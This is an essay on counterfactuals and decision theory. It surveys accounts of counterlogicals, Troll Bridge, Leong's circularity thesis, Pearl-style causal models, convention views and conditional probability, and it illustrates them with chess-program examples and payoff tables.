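On the standard account, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the nearest possible worlds where its if-clause holds. Possible worlds can differ in their history and even their laws of nature, but the same mathematics holds in all of them, so there is no possible world in which the program returns 10. Lewis counted a counterfactual as true when its if-clause holds in no possible world, because it then has no exceptions, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without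 unicorns. Stalnaker got the same result by adding an absurd world in which every sentence is true.

On this account, "if the program returned 10, it would get $10" and "if the program returned 10, it would get $0" are both true. An agent can't use counterlogicals to choose if all of them are true.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Nolan in a 1997 paper, add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic or mathematics can fail. The two sentences about the $10 can then differ in truth value. But this approach needs a way to decide which impossible worlds are nearest. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a program returns something it can't return, and how this affects other programs. They aren't sure these questions have answers.

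A useful account of counterfactuals would have to imply that the program would get $10, not $0. It would also have to leave unrelated facts unchanged and specify which other programs would have given different outputs. These presumably include an exact copy, and perhaps a program that does the same calculation in another programming language.

The answer can determine what the agent should do. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80 percent of the time. If the opponent's choice varies with the agent's, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the agent instead holds the opponent's choice fixed, defecting is better by 1.

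Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities on the supposition that a program gives an impossible output. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some possible agents choose A, so this doesn't contradict anything in mathematics. But the agent must then set aside some of what it knows about its own code and, like Leong's agent, has to decide what to set aside.

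### An unfinished proposal

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) suggests another approach, in which the agent doesn't derive its expectations about each act's outcome from proofs or conditional probabilities. Those expectations would have to match what happens when the agent actually performs the act, but a proof about crossing wouldn't automatically change them.

Suppose such an agent expects to get 10 if it crosses the troll's bridge. It would cross because of this expectation, even if it had a proof that crossing yields −10. The troll doesn't count this as a bad reason, so the agent would get 10. The step from "Q is provable" to "Q is true" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of Q, the agent can also expect 10 conditional on crossing, so its two expectations agree.

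Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree because he thinks he can construct a Dutch book against any agent for which they differ. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent would accept but that together lose money whatever happens. In the theory he is looking for, the two expectations would come to agree as the agent learns, but could still differ inside a supposition such as "suppose I had proved Q". He wrote that he hadn't yet constructed such a theory.

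A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who chooses differently from EDT. Since followers of EDT don't cross either, nobody could cross safely, and staying off would no longer seem foolish.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies a related problem, which is when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong had noted that agents that use probabilities don't face this obstacle, and the paper sketches basic results for several versions of updateless choice. But using probabilities isn't enough to solve Troll Bridge if the agent is still certain of everything it can prove.

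Logicians also still work on impossible if-clauses, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Other researchers still build agents that choose by conditional probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does this for agents that are part of the world they predict. It acknowledges that, without some restriction, the probabilities an agent needs can be undefined when its model gives one of its own acts a probability of zero.

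## Can counterfactuals be explained without circularity?

A chess program scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. In one position, it gives a bishop move a score of 1, an advantage worth one pawn, and a knight move a score of 0, an even game. The program is deterministic, so it will move the bishop whenever it reaches this position. A spectator says it could have moved the knight and would then have had only an even game. She seems to be right, but it is hard to explain why without using "could" and "would" again.

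Unlike the agents that find spurious proofs, the program doesn't try to prove what it will do. If there is any circularity here, it is in our explanation of what the spectator means, not in how the program works.

### A label inside the program

*Possibility and Could-ness* treats "could" as a label that a planning program uses. The program has to label its basic actions as reachable, or it would have nothing to search through. It then gives the same label to whatever those actions lead to. For example, if it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break a window, it can break the window. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, similarly says that a deterministic mechanism can choose by using a non-deterministic theory as a computing device.

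On this account, the program could have moved the knight because the knight move was on its list. This explains how a deterministic program can have options, but not which moves belong on the list or what scores they should get. A badly written program might give a high score to a move that loses its queen.

### Leong's circle

Chris_Leong (2021), in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, asks why agents don't use crazy counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a blog post. The natural answer, that they would do worse, is circular. To compare how agents with different ideas of what is possible would do in various possible worlds, we must already have assumed which worlds are possible. An agent that starts with one set of worlds will usually conclude that agents who use the same set choose best.

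For example, suppose a careless chess program evaluates moves as if its opponent never captures anything. It can take a pawn with its queen, but the opponent can then take the queen. A sensible program scores this capture at −8, while the careless one scores it at +1, and both score a quiet move at 0. Each set of scores favors the program that uses it, because the capture that throws away a queen by the sensible program's scores is a free pawn by the careless program's, and the sensible program turns it down.

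Leong concludes that counterfactuals, or something very like them, are a basic part of human thought, and that we can understand them only by reasoning counterfactually. Leong compares this with Kant's view that the mind supplies some of the concepts we use to interpret the world, but Leong allows that evidence can change these concepts, as relativity changed ideas about space and time. At the end of *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong admits to having almost no idea how to handle circular reasoning in general. In January 2022, Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on the thesis.

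Leong's claim is about concepts. Some philosophers go further and treat facts about what would happen as basic features of reality. *Contra counterfactism* (2021) criticizes this view for assuming that far too many things exist.

A commenter called TAG replied to Leong that an agent doesn't have to treat its own view of what is possible as the best one, and that someone who knows she isn't omniscient should listen to an expert. TAG also objected to circular justification in general, arguing that nobody would accept "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000".

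### "Could have chosen" in a deterministic world

In a December 2022 post, *Decisions*, Leong traces the puzzle to an idea of choice that we have before we think about determinism. We assume that nothing settles our choices in advance, and that the past and present are the same whichever option we take. But science seems to show that each brain state leads to only one choice. These claims can't all be true, because a different choice would need a different brain state, and so a different present. Leong gives up the first assumption. Each chooser then has only one real option, and we have to construct imaginary alternatives to compare it with.

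Leong treats the alternatives as complete histories, each with whatever past the choice requires, as on the backtracking reading. An imaginary chooser outside all of them picks the best. In one history the chess program moves its bishop. In another, it has slightly different code and moves its knight. "It could have moved the knight" means that the second history is among those the chooser compares. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the chooser compares a history worth $1,000,000 with one worth $1,000, so Leong recommends taking one box.

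This outside chooser seems to need a "could" of her own. Leong replies that she isn't part of any of the histories, so no predictor inside them is predicting her, and we can apply the ordinary idea of choice to her without trouble. That stops Newcomb's problem from arising again for her, but it leaves the ordinary idea unexplained, and Leong doubts that we can do without it. Leong also doesn't say in general how to construct the alternatives, and grants that comparing a history in which the box is full with one in which it is empty may be unfair, as a two-boxer would argue.

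*Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022) discusses Stephen Casper's argument in which someone outside the universe uses CDT to choose code for an agent inside it, and decides that the agent should follow FDT. Leong asks why we should trust an argument for replacing CDT that itself relies on CDT, and suggests that the replacement is a step in reflective equilibrium, where people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together.

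But the designer doesn't have to reject CDT. If she writes the code before a predictor reads it, she is like someone who can bind herself in advance, and two-boxers already accept that such a person should commit to taking one box.

### Questions put to a model

The prize went to tailcalled (2022) for *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*. According to tailcalled, causality is real, but people made up counterfactuals. In this view, they are a convenient way to get information from a causal model by altering it, as Pearl does.

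*Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from 2009, explains the method with a model of a beach. The season affects how sunny it is, and the sun and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season's influence on the weather, and calculate the crowd size. For the chess program, we set the move to the knight move, ignore the scores that led to the bishop move, and apply the rules of chess. The program could have moved the knight in the sense that we can put that move into the model.

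If a causal link between sun and crowds just means that more people would come if someone made it sunny, then a causal model that includes this link already contains counterfactuals, and using it to explain them is circular. tailcalled avoids this by starting from the actual history of the universe, which seems to have developed from a highly ordered starting state under fixed laws. Causality is then the process that produced this history, and we can describe that process without mentioning alternatives.

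This works well in chess. The rules assign a new position to every legal move in every position, including positions that no game will ever reach. We could write them out as a table of inputs and outputs without using the word "would". If the opponent is a program, we could do the same for its replies. With weather and people, we have to infer the table from cases we have seen and trust it for cases that never occur. This amounts to assuming what would happen in those cases, although we make much the same assumption when we predict tomorrow's weather.

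Even a complete model leaves open what to alter. *Decision theory* lists three possibilities, which are the agent's act, its physical workings, and the output of the calculation it runs. Suppose the opponent ran a copy of the chess program last night and prepared for whichever move the copy made. The program's scores are now:

| | Opponent prepared for the bishop move | Opponent prepared for the knight move |
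| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the bishop | 1 | 5 |
| Move the knight | 0 | 4 |

The program will move its bishop, so the opponent has prepared for that. If we alter only the move, the preparation stays the same, and moving the knight is worth 0 while moving the bishop is worth 1. If we alter the program's code before the opponent copies it, the preparation changes too, and moving the knight is worth 4. If the opponent instead bought the same program in a shop, altering the code on one machine doesn't change the preparation, but altering the calculation's output everywhere it is run does. Pearl's method gives an answer for each alteration, but it doesn't determine which one "could" refers to.

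tailcalled also tries to explain why people reason causally without first assuming that they would do better that way. Evolution produces many slightly different organisms, and those that reason causally have more descendants, so they become more common. A programmer could do something similar by making a thousand versions of a chess program and discarding the losers each week. This explains why sensible programs are common, but not what "could" means. tailcalled admits that Leong's circle may come back a little, because it is natural to add that the organisms spread because they reason causally.

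In another argument, tailcalled sketches a proof that someone who writes an AI program and cares only about its consequences should make it follow CDT. The proof assumes unlimited computing power and a program that affects the world only through its output. The second assumption fails if other people can read the code, as the chess opponent did. Martín Soto objected in a comment on the post that we already need a decision theory to judge whether one outperforms another. The sketch does rely on CDT's own account of which acts lead to the best results, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects that account.

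### Conventions for communicating facts

Caspar Oesterheld, who favors EDT, gave a different answer in a comment on Leong's 2021 post. Oesterheld compares the meaning of a counterfactual to that of the word "chair". Neither is precise, but people agree on them well enough to communicate. Someone who says "If it hadn't suddenly started to rain, I would have been on time" is telling her listener something about the actual morning, for example that she didn't just get lost in thought. Oesterheld thinks that using ordinary counterfactuals doesn't commit anyone to letting them guide choices, just as using the word "chair" normally doesn't commit anyone to sitting on one.

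On this view, the spectator is describing the actual chess position. She is saying that the knight was free to move and that the bishop move was stronger. There may be no further fact about what her "could" consists in, and the program can choose a move without one.

Leong agreed with almost all of this, but thought the different kinds of counterfactual probably grow out of the same intuitions. Leong had already discussed conventions in a 2019 post, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*. "Omega is a perfect predictor" seems to apply to every choice the player might make, while "Omega will predict your choice correctly" may apply only to the choice she actually makes. Leong found it puzzling that convention could matter here, because convention surely doesn't determine what a good decision is.

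The chess example suggests an answer. A commentator who says "the opponent has prepared for the program's move" could mean the bishop move or whichever move the program makes. Convention helps us work out which he means, but someone choosing the program's move needs to know what the opponent actually did, and convention doesn't determine that.

Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, also distinguishes counterfactuals about what we can control from those we use in reasoning about evidence, and argues that accounts like Lewis's run into trouble because they use a single relation for both. This supports part of Oesterheld's view, since a counterfactual that is useful in conversation may be a poor guide to action. But a causal decision theorist still has to explain counterfactuals about control.

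### Prediction without a special "could"

Another commenter on Leong's post, JBlack, thinks a counterfactual is just a model's output for an input that nobody observed. That makes it almost the same thing as a prediction. Leong objected that predictive models need counterfactuals too. TAG answered that predictions and counterfactuals both use a mechanism that is neutral between them, because the calculation is the same whether the input is something that will happen or something that might have happened.

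The chess program, for example, uses one routine to score the positions after the knight move and after the bishop move, and nothing in the routine depends on which position will actually occur. "It could have moved the knight" means that the routine accepts the position after the knight move as an input. This seems the least mysterious of the answers, and it doesn't use "could" to define "could".

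We still have to choose the routine's inputs. If the opponent has prepared, what they prepared for is one of the inputs, and someone has to decide whether to change it along with the move. TAG suggests that an agent that knows exactly what it will do can use a simplified model that omits some of what it knows. This is close to Leong's own proposal for the five-and-ten problem, and someone again has to decide what to omit.

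### Which circles do harm?

A definition that uses the word it defines doesn't help someone who doesn't know the word. If we define a possible move as one the program could make, and then define "could make" using "possible", we have explained neither term. Defining causes by what would happen, and then what would happen by causes, is circular in the same way.

Using a method to assess itself is different, because the method can fail the test. People use their eyes to read an eye chart, and they can still fail. The careless chess program can also fail by its own standards. The scores that favored taking the pawn also implied that the program would end up a pawn ahead, but it lost its queen.

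This kind of circle is harmful when no result could count against the method. The sensible program partly has this problem because it doesn't test its score of −8 for taking the pawn, just as an agent that never explores doesn't test its estimates. It could learn from other programs' games, but only by assuming that its own game would go the same way.

Some people separate explaining counterfactuals from justifying them. Leong replies that we can manipulate symbols without the concept of a counterfactual, but we can't understand what we are doing without it, because even the instructions have the form "if given this string, do that". But a conditional instruction isn't a counterfactual. The chess program follows thousands of them, and we can describe what it does with each input without saying what would have happened otherwise. We may well reason counterfactually while writing the description,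 just as a biologist uses her eyes to study eyes, but that doesn't make the description circular. Leong's thesis seems more plausible as a claim about how we justify a choice of model than as a claim about what "could" means.

### Does conditional probability remove the circle?

A follower of EDT doesn't ask what would happen if the program moved its knight. She asks how often the program wins among the cases in which it does. Suppose she has records of 200 games by other players from the same position:

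| | Wins by strong players | Wins by weak players | All wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved the knight | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Moved the bishop | 15 of 20 (75%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 39 of 100 (39%) |

The knight looks better in the last column only because strong players chose it more often. She knows the program is strong, so she should compare 60 percent with 75 percent and prefer the bishop. The usual rule is to condition on everything she knows, which she can do without counterfactuals.

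But if she can work out from the program's code that it won't move its knight, the conditional probability is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. She has to forget some of what she knows, and her answer may depend on what she forgets. If she forgets the code but remembers that the opponent prepared for the bishop, she values the knight at 0. If she forgets both and remembers only that the opponent ran a copy, she values it at 4. If she decides what to forget by asking which facts would have been the same had the program moved its knight, she is using counterfactuals again. Kment faces a similar choice about which facts to hold fixed.

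The Kennedy example, which Oesterheld also uses, raises the same difficulty. Someone who learned today that Kennedy survived should conclude that the history books are wrong, which doesn't tell us what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot him. Oesterheld notes that other conditional probabilities could come much closer to the counterfactual. We might use what people knew on the morning of the shooting, but if we chose that condition because it gave the answer we expected, we would be using the counterfactual to choose it. Oesterheld doesn't need to find such a condition, because on the convention view there is no reason to turn ordinary counterfactuals into conditional probabilities.

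For most human choices, EDT can explain "could" without circularity, because people are rarely certain what they will do and can condition on everything they know. But it doesn't remove the circularity in justifying a decision theory, since someone who defends EDT by citing the millions that one-boxers win is judging the theory by its own standard.
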